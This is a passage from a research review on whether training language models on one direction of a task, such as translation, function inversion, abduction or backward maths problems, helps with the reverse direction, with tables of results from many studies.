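| Chinese into English | 16.10 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

Some scores in the first column are close to those of a specialised translation system of similar size. In the opposite direction, the models often produced nonsense. Adding five examples to the prompt didn't help, and scores stayed between 0.00 and 0.14. Qorib and colleagues suggest that this failure is connected to the reversal curse.

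When trained on both directions of both language pairs, the same model scored above 35 each way between English and Indonesian, so its size isn't the obstacle.

The models had some knowledge of both languages even though they could translate only one way, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failure either. On two multiple-choice tests of common sense in Indonesian, where guessing scores 50%, the model trained on English into Indonesian averaged 55.3% and the one trained on Indonesian into English averaged 55.9%. Models trained only on Chinese and English scored about 50%. So the models learned about as much Indonesian from either direction, and their scores on English tests remained close to those of the model trained on both directions.

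### Prior ability or amount of training?

One simple explanation for these results is that light tuning elicits a general ability to translate, whereas heavy tuning makes the model specialized, but the three main studies differ in more than the amount of tuning.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Qorib and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | XGLM, 7.5 billion | TinyLlama design, 1.1 billion |
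| Earlier training | Mostly English, with the test languages included | 500 billion tokens in 30 languages | 162 billion tokens, 0.3% of them Indonesian or Chinese |
| Translation data | 1,024 sentence pairs | About 1,000 pairs in each of 16 directions | About 2 billion tokens |
| Stage | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | End of pretraining |
| Opposite direction | Small loss into English, large loss out of it | Slightly worse than prompting | Near zero |

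For Indonesian, 2 billion tokens is roughly 50 million sentence pairs, about 50,000 times as many as Llama-2 received. But the smaller model also could barely translate before this training, so the training had almost no existing ability to elicit.

There is strong evidence that tuning on a small dataset elicits an existing ability. Llama-2 matched or beat three general-purpose chat models of about its size after tuning on only 32 sentence pairs, spread over ten directions, which is too little data to learn a language from. Increasing the data from 32 pairs to 1,024 added an average of 2 COMET points, and increasing it again to about 75,000 added only half a point more.

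Zhu and colleagues also kept the amount of data fixed and varied how well the model already knew the languages. They trained Llama-2 on 1,024 translation pairs between English and either Icelandic or Hausa, with half the pairs in each direction. Both languages were almost absent from Llama-2's pretraining data. The model improved only modestly in them. It wrote words in the right language, but the meaning was often far from the original. Training in both directions helped less here than training in one direction had helped with languages the model already knew.

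The claim that heavy tuning makes a model specialise has much weaker support. Qorib and colleagues' models scored below the model without translation data, which suggests some interference, but the drop from 1.52 to 0.07 mostly reflects how little ability there was to lose. Their results don't show whether a capable model would lose the opposite direction after the same training. Testing this would require training a model such as Llama-2 on millions of pairs in one direction and measuring the other as training went on. None of the three studies did this, and the 75,000-pair run can't answer the question because it covered both directions.

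There is some indirect evidence that heavier training changes a model more deeply. *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined which parts of Llama-2 7B matter most for translation before and after further training. Ordinary fine-tuning on translations hardly changed them, while continued pretraining on a billion tokens of general text changed them considerably. But this text wasn't translation data in one direction, and a change in the parts that matter most needn't mean a loss of ability.

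A better reading of the near-zero scores is that these models learned translation as a new skill, and only in one direction. Part of that skill is thousands of facts about which words correspond, such as that "rumah" is Indonesian for "house". A model trained on "rumah" only before "house" is in much the same position as one trained on an invented celebrity's name only before a description. On this reading, translation is subject to the reversal curse unless pretraining has already supplied the correspondences in both directions.

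### What the two directions share inside a model

Training on one direction can help the other only if the two use some of the same components of the model. Zhang and colleagues looked for shared components among the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. They asked Llama-2 for the Chinese translation of a single word, then changed the prompt to ask for "Nothing" instead of Chinese. They copied the activity of one head at a time from the run with the changed prompt into the run with the original, and measured how much the model's score for the correct word changed.

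Fewer than 5% of the attention heads mattered much. The two directions of a language pair shared more than 70% of their important heads.

The researchers then tuned only the heads that matter for English into Chinese, and tested the model on Czech and Japanese. The scores are BLEU:

| Tested direction | Before tuning | Heads for English into Chinese | Random heads | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
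| English into Czech | 4.4 | 20.8 | 15.8 | 20.2 |
| Czech into English | 23.7 | 33.5 | 29.1 | 31.9 |
| English into Japanese | 6.1 | 15.3 | 11.3 | 15.2 |
| Japanese into English | 10.8 | 18.7 | 14.0 | 17.4 |

This may not be transfer from one direction to four others, because the choice of heads is separate from the choice of training data, and the paper doesn't specify which directions the data for this test covered. If they included Czech and Japanese, the experiment shows that different directions rely on the same heads, not that the model learned one direction from another. Tuning random heads also produced 40% to 70% of the improvement, so much of what the model learned doesn't depend on these particular heads. That would make sense if most of the improvement came from recognising the task.

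In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) propose more broadly that a language model translates by converting the source sentence into an "interlingua", an internal representation that doesn't belong to any one language, then writing the target sentence from it. If they are right, a model that can read and write both English and German doesn't need a separate mechanism for each direction.

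One of their tests predicts the BLEU score for every combination of languages from a source S to a target T with the formula

BLEU(S, T) ≈ μ + α_S + β_T

Here μ is the overall average, α_S depends only on the source language, and β_T depends only on the target, so no term is specific to a language pair. The formula explained 93% of the variation in scores for Llama-3.1-8B and 88% for Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model.

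An interlingua would produce this pattern, but other mechanisms could too. A model with a separate mechanism for each language pair would also fit the formula if each mechanism's quality depended mainly on how much text the model was trained on in the two languages. The target language accounts for most of the variation, partly because BLEU compares only the words of the output.

Interventions on the model provide more direct evidence. Brinton and colleagues estimated the effect of every attention head on 56 translation directions among eight languages. The most widely shared heads ranked in the top 20 for all 56 directions. Disabling the ten most helpful heads for a target language reduced BLEU about twice as much as disabling random heads in the same layers. It also made the models worse at multiple-choice questions that involve no translation, so these heads aren't specific to translation.

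Finally, the researchers fine-tuned two models to improve translation from Xhosa, a South African language, into English. One version of the training data contained translations between Xhosa and English in both directions. The other contained no translations, only separate texts, 80% of them in Xhosa. For Llama-3.1-8B, the translations raised BLEU from 16.84 to 24.88, and the separate texts raised it to 24.81, or 99% of the same improvement. For a smaller Aya model, the separate texts gave 73% of the improvement that translations did.

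This suggests that training on Xhosa into English could also help with the reverse direction by teaching the model Xhosa, at least when the loss includes the source sentence. Knowing Xhosa better should help with both directions. But Qorib and colleagues' models learned Indonesian too and still couldn't reverse their translations. The benefit probably requires a model that already represents the two languages in a shared way. Brinton and colleagues limit their claim to fully trained models, and acknowledge that a model may need to see some translations during pretraining to develop a shared representation.

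### Why translating into English is easier

Even without fine-tuning on one direction, a model doesn't translate equally well in both. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved 200 checkpoints during training. Half the text was English, and the researchers included no translation data on purpose. They tested each checkpoint on single-word translation in all 72 directions between the languages.

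Early in training, after 7 to 15 billion tokens, up to 56% of the model's answers were copies of the source word or of an example in the prompt. At about 11 billion tokens, it began to translate between words that share no tokens, such as most English-Japanese pairs. Around the same time, it became more accurate at translating into English than out of it. Körner and colleagues attribute this gap to the large share of English in the training text.

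Qorib and colleagues found a similar result. In one version of their training data, they separated every Indonesian sentence from its translation and put an unrelated English sentence after it. The resulting model scored 14.69 for Indonesian into English but only 1.98 for English into Indonesian. A model can apparently learn to translate into English to some extent from text that never places a sentence beside its translation, but translating into Indonesian seems to need more than that.

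This gap can't explain why Llama-2 translated so badly out of English after being trained to translate into English, because the comparison model started with the same gap. Copying may be part of the explanation. In Körner and colleagues' model, parameters in the lowest three layers strongly influence whether it copies. Halving them reduced copying of the source word and lowered translation accuracy by less than 4 percentage points. If copying is largely separate from translating, fine-tuning could make a model copy more without damaging its ability to translate. Llama-2's repetition of English sentences looks like an example of this, but nobody has examined the same parameters in the fine-tuned Llama-2.

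Grosse and colleagues (2023) estimated the influence of individual training texts and found that reversing the order of a text's phrases greatly weakened its effect. If the same holds for translations, training on a pair with German before English does little to help the model predict that German sentence from the English one. The transfer in Llama-2 would then have to come from something more general than the individual sentence pairs, such as recognising that the task is to translate. For example, its word-by-word way of translating carried over to untrained directions.

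### Using one direction to reward the other

An inverse task can also help by checking the forward one. Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, did this with NLLB, a family of models built for translation among some 200 languages. They used only English sentences:

1. The model translates an English sentence into another language, making four different attempts.
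2. The same model translates each attempt back into English, again several times.
3. A program compares each result with the original sentence using chrF++, a score based mainly on shared sequences of characters.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the outputs with above-average scores more likely.

The last step subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four attempts earn 70, 60, 50 and 60, the first gets +1.41, the third gets −1.41, and the others get 0.

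A model could earn a high reward without translating anything, because leaving the sentence in English both times would recover it perfectly. Attia and Fikri therefore also compared the outward translations with human ones, and the results suggest that the model didn't do this. The first two columns below show chrF++ scores for this comparison, for the model with 600 million parameters. The last two show how close in meaning the English at the end of the round trip is to the original, on a scale where 1 is best.

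| Language | From English, before | From English, after | Back in English, before | Back in English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.38 | 28.13 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Wolof | 20.73 | 23.96 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Dyula | 18.03 | 22.50 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Friulian | 45.75 | 47.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 48.80 | 52.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.07 | 43.97 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Translation from English improved for all six languages, both in this model and in one twice its size. Text in five of the languages also became more fluent, as measured by separate language models trained on each language.

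The standard alternative is back-translation, which uses the inverse task to produce training data instead of rewards. For example, the model translates real Wolof sentences into English, then trains on translating the English back into the original Wolof. With the smaller model, round-trip training did better than back-translation on four languages and worse on Russian and Bhojpuri. Round-trip training also needs no text in the target language, which helps with languages that have little written material.

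The results depend heavily on the choice of reward. When Attia and Fikri replaced chrF++ with BLEURT, a neural network that rates translations, the model learned to produce outputs that BLEURT rated highly, but the quality of its translations into Aymara collapsed.

It is less certain whether translation into English also improved. The English at the end of the round trip got closer to the original in five of the six languages, and Attia and Fikri take this to mean that both directions improved. But the model was translating its own output. If its Wolof now preserves more of the original meaning, the English will be closer to the original even if the model is no better at translating from Wolof. A direct test would have both versions of the model translate the same human-written Wolof sentences.

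The training may still involve some transfer between directions. The paper describes training the model on the translation back into English, but it is unclear whether the outward translation is also trained directly. If it isn't, its improvement must come through the weights that the two directions share. Even then, NLLB could already translate both ways before this training, so the result would be more like the successful transfer in Llama-2 than like learning a new direction.

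## Training models to invert functions, programs and logical steps

A rule links the input of a function or program to its output, and a model that knows the rule can often compute the input from the output. Transfer between the two directions is therefore more plausible here than for isolated facts. For example, a model can't work out an invented celebrity's name from the title of a film, so it has to recall the name. Only a few studies test for transfer. Others train a model on both directions, or train and test it only on the inverse task.

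### Learning a function from its outputs

The clearest test is in *Connecting the Dots*, which fine-tuned ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict the outputs of 19 simple functions, such as adding 14 or multiplying by 3. Each function had a random six-letter name, and the inputs were whole numbers from −99 to 98. No training example defined a function or required the model to predict an input.

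Suppose the function qwyxbb subtracts 1. In one training example, it turns −75 into −76. In the test question, the model must give a possible n for which qwyxbb(n) = −76, so the right answer is −75. If several inputs give the same output, any of them is correct. For example, if a function divides by 3 and rounds down, then 15, 16 and 17 all give 5.

The fine-tuned models gave a correct input 60% of the time, and *Connecting the Dots* compares this with a baseline of 11%.

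That baseline makes the result look a little better than it is, because a model can get some of these answers right without inverting anything. Four of the functions return the input unchanged, its remainder after division by 2 or by 3, or the larger of the input and −2. For all four, the output is also a correct answer, so the model could repeat it. A fifth function changes the sign, so running it forwards on the output also gives the right answer. Two others return only True or False, and a guess is right about half the time. If the test covered all 19 functions equally, a model using these shortcuts would get about 32% of the answers right, and the models still did much better than that.

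In another version of the experiment, each of the 20 functions adds or subtracts a constant, such as 883, so the shortcuts of repeating the output or running the function forwards never give the right answer. The fine-tuned models could invert these functions too. They are also unlikely to have relied on memorised pairs, because inputs from −1,999 to 1,998 give almost 80,000 pairs of input and output, and only about 48,000 of the training examples showed a single pair.

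The paper suggests that the reversal curse might not apply because the functions are simple rules rather than arbitrary links between new entities, and because the model already learned to invert such functions during pretraining.

In a discussion of *Connecting the Dots* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a commenter explained how this might work. GPT-3.5 could already answer questions about subtracting 1 when the prompt described the function. On this account, each training step on qwyxbb strengthens the link between that name and the model's existing concept of subtracting 1. Once the name brings up the concept, the model can do everything with qwyxbb that it could already do with subtraction.

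If this is right, the model never has to use the new link in reverse. The question about −76 includes the name qwyxbb, so the model can go from the name to the rule, as in training, and then invert the rule using arithmetic it had already learned. A question about Daphne Barrington's film mentions the film but not her name, so the model has to go from the film to the name, the reverse of the direction it was trained on.

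In another test, closer to the celebrity question, the researchers described a function and asked which of five names it belonged to. The models could do this to some extent. But the question listed the names, so a model could work forwards from each one, as with the multiple-choice questions about celebrities.

One of the researchers agreed that this explanation was possible, but pointed out that the models learned to predict outputs much more reliably than they learned to answer other questions about the functions. The models struggled even with some forward questions. When applying two functions in a row, they were right only 23% of the time, compared with a baseline of 8%. They had to answer all of these questions without writing out any steps.

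Fine-tuning on these examples worked better than putting them in the prompt. With up to 200 of them in its prompt, GPT-3.5 did better than the baseline on questions about the functions, but generally worse than after fine-tuning. This is the opposite of the result for invented celebrities, probably because a list of inputs and outputs helps only if the model can work out the rule. The researchers take the poor results with prompts as a sign that the fine-tuned models had learned the rules during training, and weren't working them out from remembered examples each time. (The comparison isn't quite even, since fine-tuning used about 5,000 relevant examples for each question.)

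In a small early experiment on ordinary arithmetic, researchers fine-tuned two other OpenAI models, Babbage and Davinci, on 200 examples of one task and then 10 examples of another, and compared the results with training on the 10 examples alone. In both models, training on addition first helped with subtraction much more than training on subtraction first helped with addition. This is weak evidence about inversion, because the models also trained on a few examples of the task they were tested on. The difference may only mean that the models were already good at addition and had less room to improve.

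### From causes to effects

*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on abduction, then tested them on a range of other tasks, including a forward one. In some training problems, the model chooses between explanations. In others, it comes up with one, such as a missing fact or the rule behind a list of inputs and outputs.

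Salimi and colleagues took some of their data from Balanced COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects. A cause question might state that a street was wet and ask whether rain or a parade was the more likely cause. An effect question might state that it rained and ask which of two things happened as a result. They used the dataset to train abduction and kept the effect questions for testing.

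All four models improved on the effect questions and on all ten of the other new tasks, by an average of 7.4 points across the whole set. Several of these tasks involve abduction, such as solving murder mysteries, diagnosing patients and debugging code. But the models also improved on tasks included as non-abductive controls, such as general reasoning questions. The gains on the effect questions may therefore come from a general improvement in reasoning.

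Salimi and colleagues also trained a control model on a matched mixture of generic reasoning problems. Only a gain beyond the control's would be evidence that practising abduction in particular helps forward reasoning.

The reward is the average of three scores. The first is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is the share of the evidence that the model's reasoning takes into account. The third is 1 if the model reasons from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and reasons back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it mixes the two. A correct answer that uses two of three pieces of evidence and reasons from the evidence to an explanation therefore earns (1 + 2/3 + 1)/3, or about 0.89.

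The disfavoured approach resembles the search that found Dominic Mullins, which started from candidate names. But training with rewards for correct answers alone gave 4.7 points of the improvement and the rewards for reasoning added only 2.7, so most of the improvement didn't depend on rewarding the model for reasoning in a particular way.

### When the forward rule gets in the way

In the function experiments, GPT-3.5 could rely on arithmetic it already knew in both directions. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026) examined what happens when a model that has just learned a forward procedure has to learn its reverse.

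Shapiro modified Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, so that its middle 12 layers can run several times before it answers. The prompt contains a jumbled list of rules, such as "Ben passes to Max", "Max passes to Eve" and "Eve passes to Kai", followed by the question of who comes three steps after Ben. The model learned during training to follow one rule each time the middle layers run, so that its internal state represents Max after one run, Eve after two and Kai after three.

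The model learned a procedure that it could extend to longer chains. It was still about 70% accurate at 18 steps, roughly 1.5 times the length of the longest chain on which it had been graded step by step in training.

Shapiro then tried to teach the forward model to follow the rules backwards, from Kai to Ben. The reverse task could be learned on its own, since a model trained only on it got 63 of 64 questions right. But no version of the forward model learned it while keeping both its forward skill and its general abilities, whether the further training adjusted 6 million parameters or 180 million.

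This experiment measures interference instead of transfer, since the model was trained on the reverse task. But if forward training had taught the model something it could use in both directions, the reverse task should have been easy to add. The two tasks may conflict because the same layers carry out every step, so changing them to look names up backwards also disturbs the forward lookup. Rewriting the rules in the opposite order ("Max receives from Ben") would avoid the conflict, because the reverse question would then need only a forward lookup.

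The model is small and the procedure unusual, so the result may not apply to large models that write out their reasoning. Those models can find the rule in the list that ends in "Kai" and write down the name before it, with no change to their weights.

### Training only on inversion

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find a function's inputs but not to predict its outputs. Each prompt contains an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model has to find two or more inputs that produce this output. Because the code is in the prompt, the model doesn't have to learn the functions, only how to invert them.

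The training is a form of RLVR. If a question asks for k inputs and the model submits m, of which c are both correct and different from each other, the score is

min(c, k) / max(k, m)

If a question asks for two answers and a model submits four, two of them correct, the model scores 2/4. A model therefore can't earn full marks by submitting a long list of guesses.

The training questions used 18 functions, gave outputs of four to six digits and required two inputs. The trained model scored about 90% on the same kind of question about six new functions. It stayed above 80% when the questions required three to six inputs. But it scored only 6% on functions whose output differs in length from the input, and the training set had no such functions.

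Pang and Wang had another model sort the written reasoning into two strategies. In derivation, the model works backwards through the function and considers alternatives only where it has to. In enumeration, it guesses whole inputs and tests them. The trained model used derivation for 85% of the ordinary questions but for less than half of those in the three hardest sets. Most of its failures in those sets came from listing guesses until it ran out of space.

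An invented function shows why this matters. Suppose that it replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and that the output is 413. Derivation takes three short steps. The first digit of the input must be 4 or 9, the next 1 or 6, and the last 3 or 8, which gives eight valid inputs. With enumeration, the chance that a random guess is right falls quickly as the output gets longer:

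| Digits in the output | Valid inputs | Chance that a guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 of 10,000 | 1 in 625 |
| 6 | 64 of 1 million | 1 in 15,625 |
| 10 | 1,024 of 10 billion | 1 in 9,765,625 |

Pang and Wang point out that a step of derivation can rule out many possible inputs at once, whereas a wrong guess rules out only one. They argue that rewarding correct answers therefore favours derivation indirectly, even though nobody grades the reasoning. This indirect reward wasn't enough to make their own model keep using derivation on unfamiliar problems.

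Adding one-to-one functions to the training data made the model much more accurate on the harder questions, where it used derivation nearly twice as often as the old model. On ordinary questions, the two models did about equally well. The added questions, which have only one right answer, made up half of the new training set. The improvement is surprising at first, because these questions weren't clearly harder and looked less like the test, which always asks for several inputs.

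Pang and Wang's explanation is that each backward step is more certain with a one-to-one function, so the model gets more practice at derivation. Another reason may be that guessing rarely works when only one input is right. In the invented example, a random guess at a four-digit input works 1 time in 625, but it would work only 1 time in 10,000 if the function were one-to-one.

All five of their main test sets require the model to find inputs, so they measure whether inversion transfers from easy problems to hard ones, not whether it improves forward computation. It plausibly could, because a model that checks a proposed input has to run the function forwards. This would be easy to test by giving the model the same functions and inputs and asking for the outputs.

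### Training on deduction and abduction together

In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on both directions in an artificial world, which let them control everything the models had seen. They pretrained a 107-million-parameter model on short stories in which people own, lend, sell, break and repair objects, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

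In the deduction task, the model follows the events forwards, for example to say who has an object at the end. In the abduction task, the story leaves out an event or a starting fact, and the model has to supply it. In one story, Charity breaks an ivory chess piece, and in the next event involving the piece, Esther repairs it. Charity owned the piece after the first event and Esther owned it before the second, so its owner must have changed in between. In the missing event, Charity exchanged it for Esther's ebony cane.

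A gift would also have moved the chess piece from Charity to Esther, so the answer also depends on what happened to the cane. Gifts and sales are even harder to tell apart because both change an object's owner in the same way. The checker accepts different descriptions of the same event, but if it treats a gift and a sale as different events, some abduction questions don't contain enough information to determine the answer.

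The stories vary in how many events affect the object (1 to 10) and in how much else happens (on a scale from 1 to 6). Each of the 15 training sets covers a different selection of these 60 combinations. Every set contains 140,000 deduction problems, 60,000 abduction problems and 20,000 problems of two other kinds. Zhu and colleagues measured how often at least one of 128 attempts was correct, before and after reinforcement learning. An attempt counts as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning steps are right.

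Deduction still improved on combinations that the training set didn't cover, by somewhat more than half as much as on those it did. Abduction got worse on average. Of the ten training sets the researchers checked, six led to a statistically significant decline and four to no significant change.

Five of those six declines were between 0.7 and 4.8 percentage points. The sixth was 17.9 points and came from a training set that left out only the easiest stories, which pretraining had already covered. That decline therefore looks more like forgetting than a failure to extend abduction to new cases.

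Training sets that improved deduction on a given combination also tended to improve abduction on it. Among the four sets that mainly varied the number of events, the correlation between the two gains was 0.62. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two tasks share a skill, since working backwards through a story also requires predicting what each event does.

This correlation isn't evidence that training on one task improves the other, because all 15 sets contained both. Each set also covered the same combinations in both tasks, so the gains could line up even if the model learned the tasks separately. Shared coverage doesn't fully explain the correlation, because the other two kinds of problem covered the same combinations and most of their correlations with deduction and abduction were weak. But those problems concern family relationships, so they depend less on how many things happen to an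 object.

To choose the mixture, Zhu and colleagues also trained some models on deduction alone and others on abduction alone, and found both less stable than mixed training. A larger share of abduction problems improved abduction but sometimes worsened results on other tasks. This suggests that deduction problems don't teach abduction as well as abduction problems do.

Abduction also depended more on what the researchers rewarded. When they rewarded only the final answer, reinforcement learning made the model worse at abduction, even though more than a quarter of its training problems were abductive. Giving some of the reward for correct reasoning steps prevented this.

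Larger models did better at both tasks, but the gap remained. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on a single attempt. The first three models had the same training, while the last two are general-purpose models prompted with three worked examples.

| Model | Deduction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|
| 51 million parameters | 46.6% | 20.7% |
| 107 million parameters | 55.9% | 23.5% |
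| 1.02 billion parameters | 65.5% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 26.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.4 was barely better at abduction than a model with 107 million parameters. This result probably understates GPT-5.4's ability, because it had to reproduce a style of backward reasoning from three examples, whereas the small model had trained on that style extensively. The gap between the two tasks is also hard to interpret if some abduction questions have more than one reasonable answer.

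In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also trained a model in both directions, but on problems it made up itself. Each problem leaves out a program, its input or its output, and the model has to supply the missing part. Besides deduction and abduction, this gives a third task, induction, in which the model writes the program. Python can check every answer, so the method needs no problems written by people.

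The same model proposes and solves the problems. Its reward for proposing a problem is 1 minus its success rate on that problem, so the reward is 0.75 for a problem it solves in one attempt out of four. The reward is zero for a problem it always or never solves, because it learns little from either kind.

This training raised the average maths score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model by 15.2 points, although none of the problems came from a maths dataset. The gain shows transfer from programs to mathematics, but not whether practice at finding inputs helps with predicting outputs, because the model trained on both tasks.

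Abduction and deduction are hard to separate even within a single abduction problem. Zhao and colleagues found that the model's answers grew longest on abduction, because it tried one input after another until the output matched. Each try is a small deduction problem, so a model trained only on abduction would still get practice at running programs forwards.

Removing one kind of problem from the training would show how much that kind contributes to the overall result. To measure transfer between the two directions, the researchers would also have to test the model on the kind they removed. General maths and coding benchmarks can't measure this transfer because they mix many skills.

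### Forward and backward questions about the same program

If a model relies on the same understanding of a program in both directions, it should usually get the backward question right when it gets the forward one right. *The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that can test this without any training. Of its 445 pairs of questions about Python programs, 298 are based on programs from CRUXEval.

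Suppose a program scans a string and stops early if it finds two digits in a row. The forward task is to predict which lines will run on the input "ab1c". The backward task is to change the input so that the program takes a branch it missed, in this case the early stop, for example by changing it to "ab12". These tasks are only loosely inverse, because the backward task has a new goal and doesn't start from the answer to the forward one.

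Hasanov and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that models with high scores on one kind of question couldn't always answer both kinds about the same program. Larger models and models trained for reasoning didn't always do better.

A lower score on pairs isn't by itself evidence that the two abilities are separate, because getting two questions right is harder than getting one right. For example, a model that answers 70% of the forward questions and 60% of the backward ones correctly could get anywhere from 30% to 60% of the pairs right, and would get 42% if success on one question were independent of success on the other. A score well above 42% would fit a shared ability, but it could also mean that some programs are hard to follow in either direction.

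## Training on backward versions of reasoning questions

Maths word problems have a more exact inverse than questions about a program's branches, and the inverse is easy to write. Word problems are therefore a direct test of whether training on the inverse task improves the forward one. Several studies have trained models on backward questions and tested them on ordinary ones, and most report gains. But most also gave the models more data or more varied data, which could also explain the gains.

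### Making a backward question

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *MetaMath*, give the example of James, who buys 5 packs of beef that weigh 4 pounds each, at $5.50 per pound. The ordinary question is how much he pays. The beef weighs 5 × 4 = 20 pounds, so the answer is 20 × $5.50 = $110.

The backward question replaces the 5 with x, states that the answer is $110, and asks for x. One pack costs 4 × $5.50 = $22, and 110 / 22 = 5, so James bought 5 packs. The model has to work out which calculation to undo. The prompt contains all the information it needs, so it doesn't have to recall a fact in reverse, as it would for a question about an invented celebrity.

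The hidden number must affect the answer, and only one value of it may fit. In some questions, though, a model can work out the hidden number without the answer to the original question. *Fill in the Blank* (Deb, Oza and colleagues, 2023) reports one about a mother of octuplets who dresses three quarters of them in purple and the rest in blue. If the share in blue is hidden, the model can calculate it from the share in purple.

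Deb and colleagues made backward versions of 1,272 of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, by hiding the second number in each. They gave the models eight worked examples in the prompt and did no fine-tuning.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Backward questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.8% | 38.6% |
| PaLM-2 | 60.5% | 15.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.4% | 10.8% |
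| Llama-2 70B | 37.0% | 6.8% |

Part of the gap comes from the wording. GPT-3.5's score on backward questions rose to 36.1% when the model first rewrote each question to state the known answer and ask for x. These models are old, but *ReverseMath* (2026), which builds its questions in much the same way, reports that many models still give unstable results when a problem is inverted.

### MetaMath and the first gains

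Yu and colleagues included backward questions in their training data. GPT-3.5 wrote new solutions to existing questions, reworded the questions, and solved backward versions of them. The researchers kept only solutions that reached the right answer and fine-tuned Llama-2 on these data.

"MetaMath: Bootstrap Your Own Mathematical Questions for Large Language Models" introduced a test set of 1,270 backward questions made from GSM8K. Earlier open models did much worse on these than on the ordinary questions. The paper's model, MetaMath, outperformed those models on both sets, but it had trained on backward questions in the same format.

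For the ordinary questions, the researchers added one kind of data at a time:

| Training data made from GSM8K | Examples | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training set | 7,473 | 41.6% | 50.9% |
| New solutions | 80,000 | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| New solutions and reworded questions | 160,000 | 60.6% | 68.1% |
| The same, plus backward questions | 240,000 | 64.4% | 72.3% |

Backward questions seem to add about 4 points, but they also make the training set half as large again.

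Yu and colleagues also ran an experiment that controls for the amount of data. They started with 80,000 new solutions and added 20,000 examples of a single kind. Adding more solutions raised the 7B model's accuracy by 0.1 points, and adding reworded questions raised it by 0.4. Adding backward questions raised it by 2.3 or 2.6 points, depending on how the questions stated the known answer. So with equal amounts of data, backward questions still added about 2 points more than the other kinds, or roughly 30 more correct answers on the test.

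Yu and colleagues attribute this gain to variety. They measured how far each new question was from the most similar existing one, and the kinds of questions that were further away helped more. But the backward questions were also the furthest away, so this experiment can't separate the effect of direction from that of variety.

A second matched comparison used the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With 2, 3, 4 and 12, one solution is (2 × 3 − 4) × 12. A backward version swaps 24 with one of the numbers, so the player might have to make 2 from 24, 3, 4 and 12. A model trained on 6,052 forward examples solved 10.2% of the ordinary puzzles, and another trained on 4,000 forward and 2,052 backward examples solved 12.0%. The difference is about 12 puzzles out of 681, which could easily be chance.

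### RevThink

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners*, extended the idea beyond mathematics with a method called RevThink. A large teacher model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, prepares the training data for a smaller student:

1. The teacher solves the original question, and the researchers keep the solution only if its answer is right.
2. The teacher sees the question and its answer, and writes a backward question.
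3. The teacher solves the backward question.
4. The teacher checks whether the backward solution agrees with the original question, and the researchers discard the example if it doesn't.

The student then trains on three equally weighted tasks: writing the forward solution from the original question, writing the backward question from the original question, and writing the backward solution from the backward question. The method adds no steps at test time, when the student sees only ordinary questions and answers them in the usual way.

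The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on eight datasets covering common sense, science, mathematics, tables, dates and whether one statement follows from another. They compared RevThink with ordinary distillation, which trains the student only on the teacher's forward solutions, and with three ways of adding forward data.

| Training | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, all eight | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, all eight |
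|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 50.6% | 41.1% | 46.8% |
| Ordinary distillation | 56.2% | 56.1% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| With reworded questions | 55.1% | 55.4% | 53.1% | 53.2% |
| With new questions | 58.7% | 56.6% | 56.4% | 54.3% |
| With a second solution per question | 59.1% | 57.5% | 57.4% | 56.7% |
| RevThink | 60.9% | 63.2% | 57.2% | 61.2% |

On average, RevThink beat ordinary distillation by about 7 points and the best alternative by about 5. Training on new forward questions is a useful control because it adds variety without reversing the questions. On GSM8K, RevThink beat this control by 2.2 points with Mistral and 0.8 with Gemma.

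The gains were very uneven across datasets. Nearly half of Mistral's average gain over training on a second solution came from questions about dates, where it scored 70.4% rather than 49.1%. More than half of Gemma's came from questions about tables. On the math word problems in GSM8K, where the inverse is clearest, Mistral gained 1.8 points and Gemma lost 0.2. If the models were learning to invert problems, we would expect mathematics to benefit most. Within MATH, a set of competition problems, RevThink did help more with subjects the researchers consider easier to invert. It improved scores in algebra and counting, but not noticeably in number theory.

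RevThink also gives the student three things to learn from each question instead of one. Chen and colleagues found that it used only slightly more training tokens than training on a second solution. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, RevThink beat ordinary distillation while using a tenth as many training questions. Even with three tasks per question, it had less than a third as many training targets, so the amount of training data alone can't explain the result.

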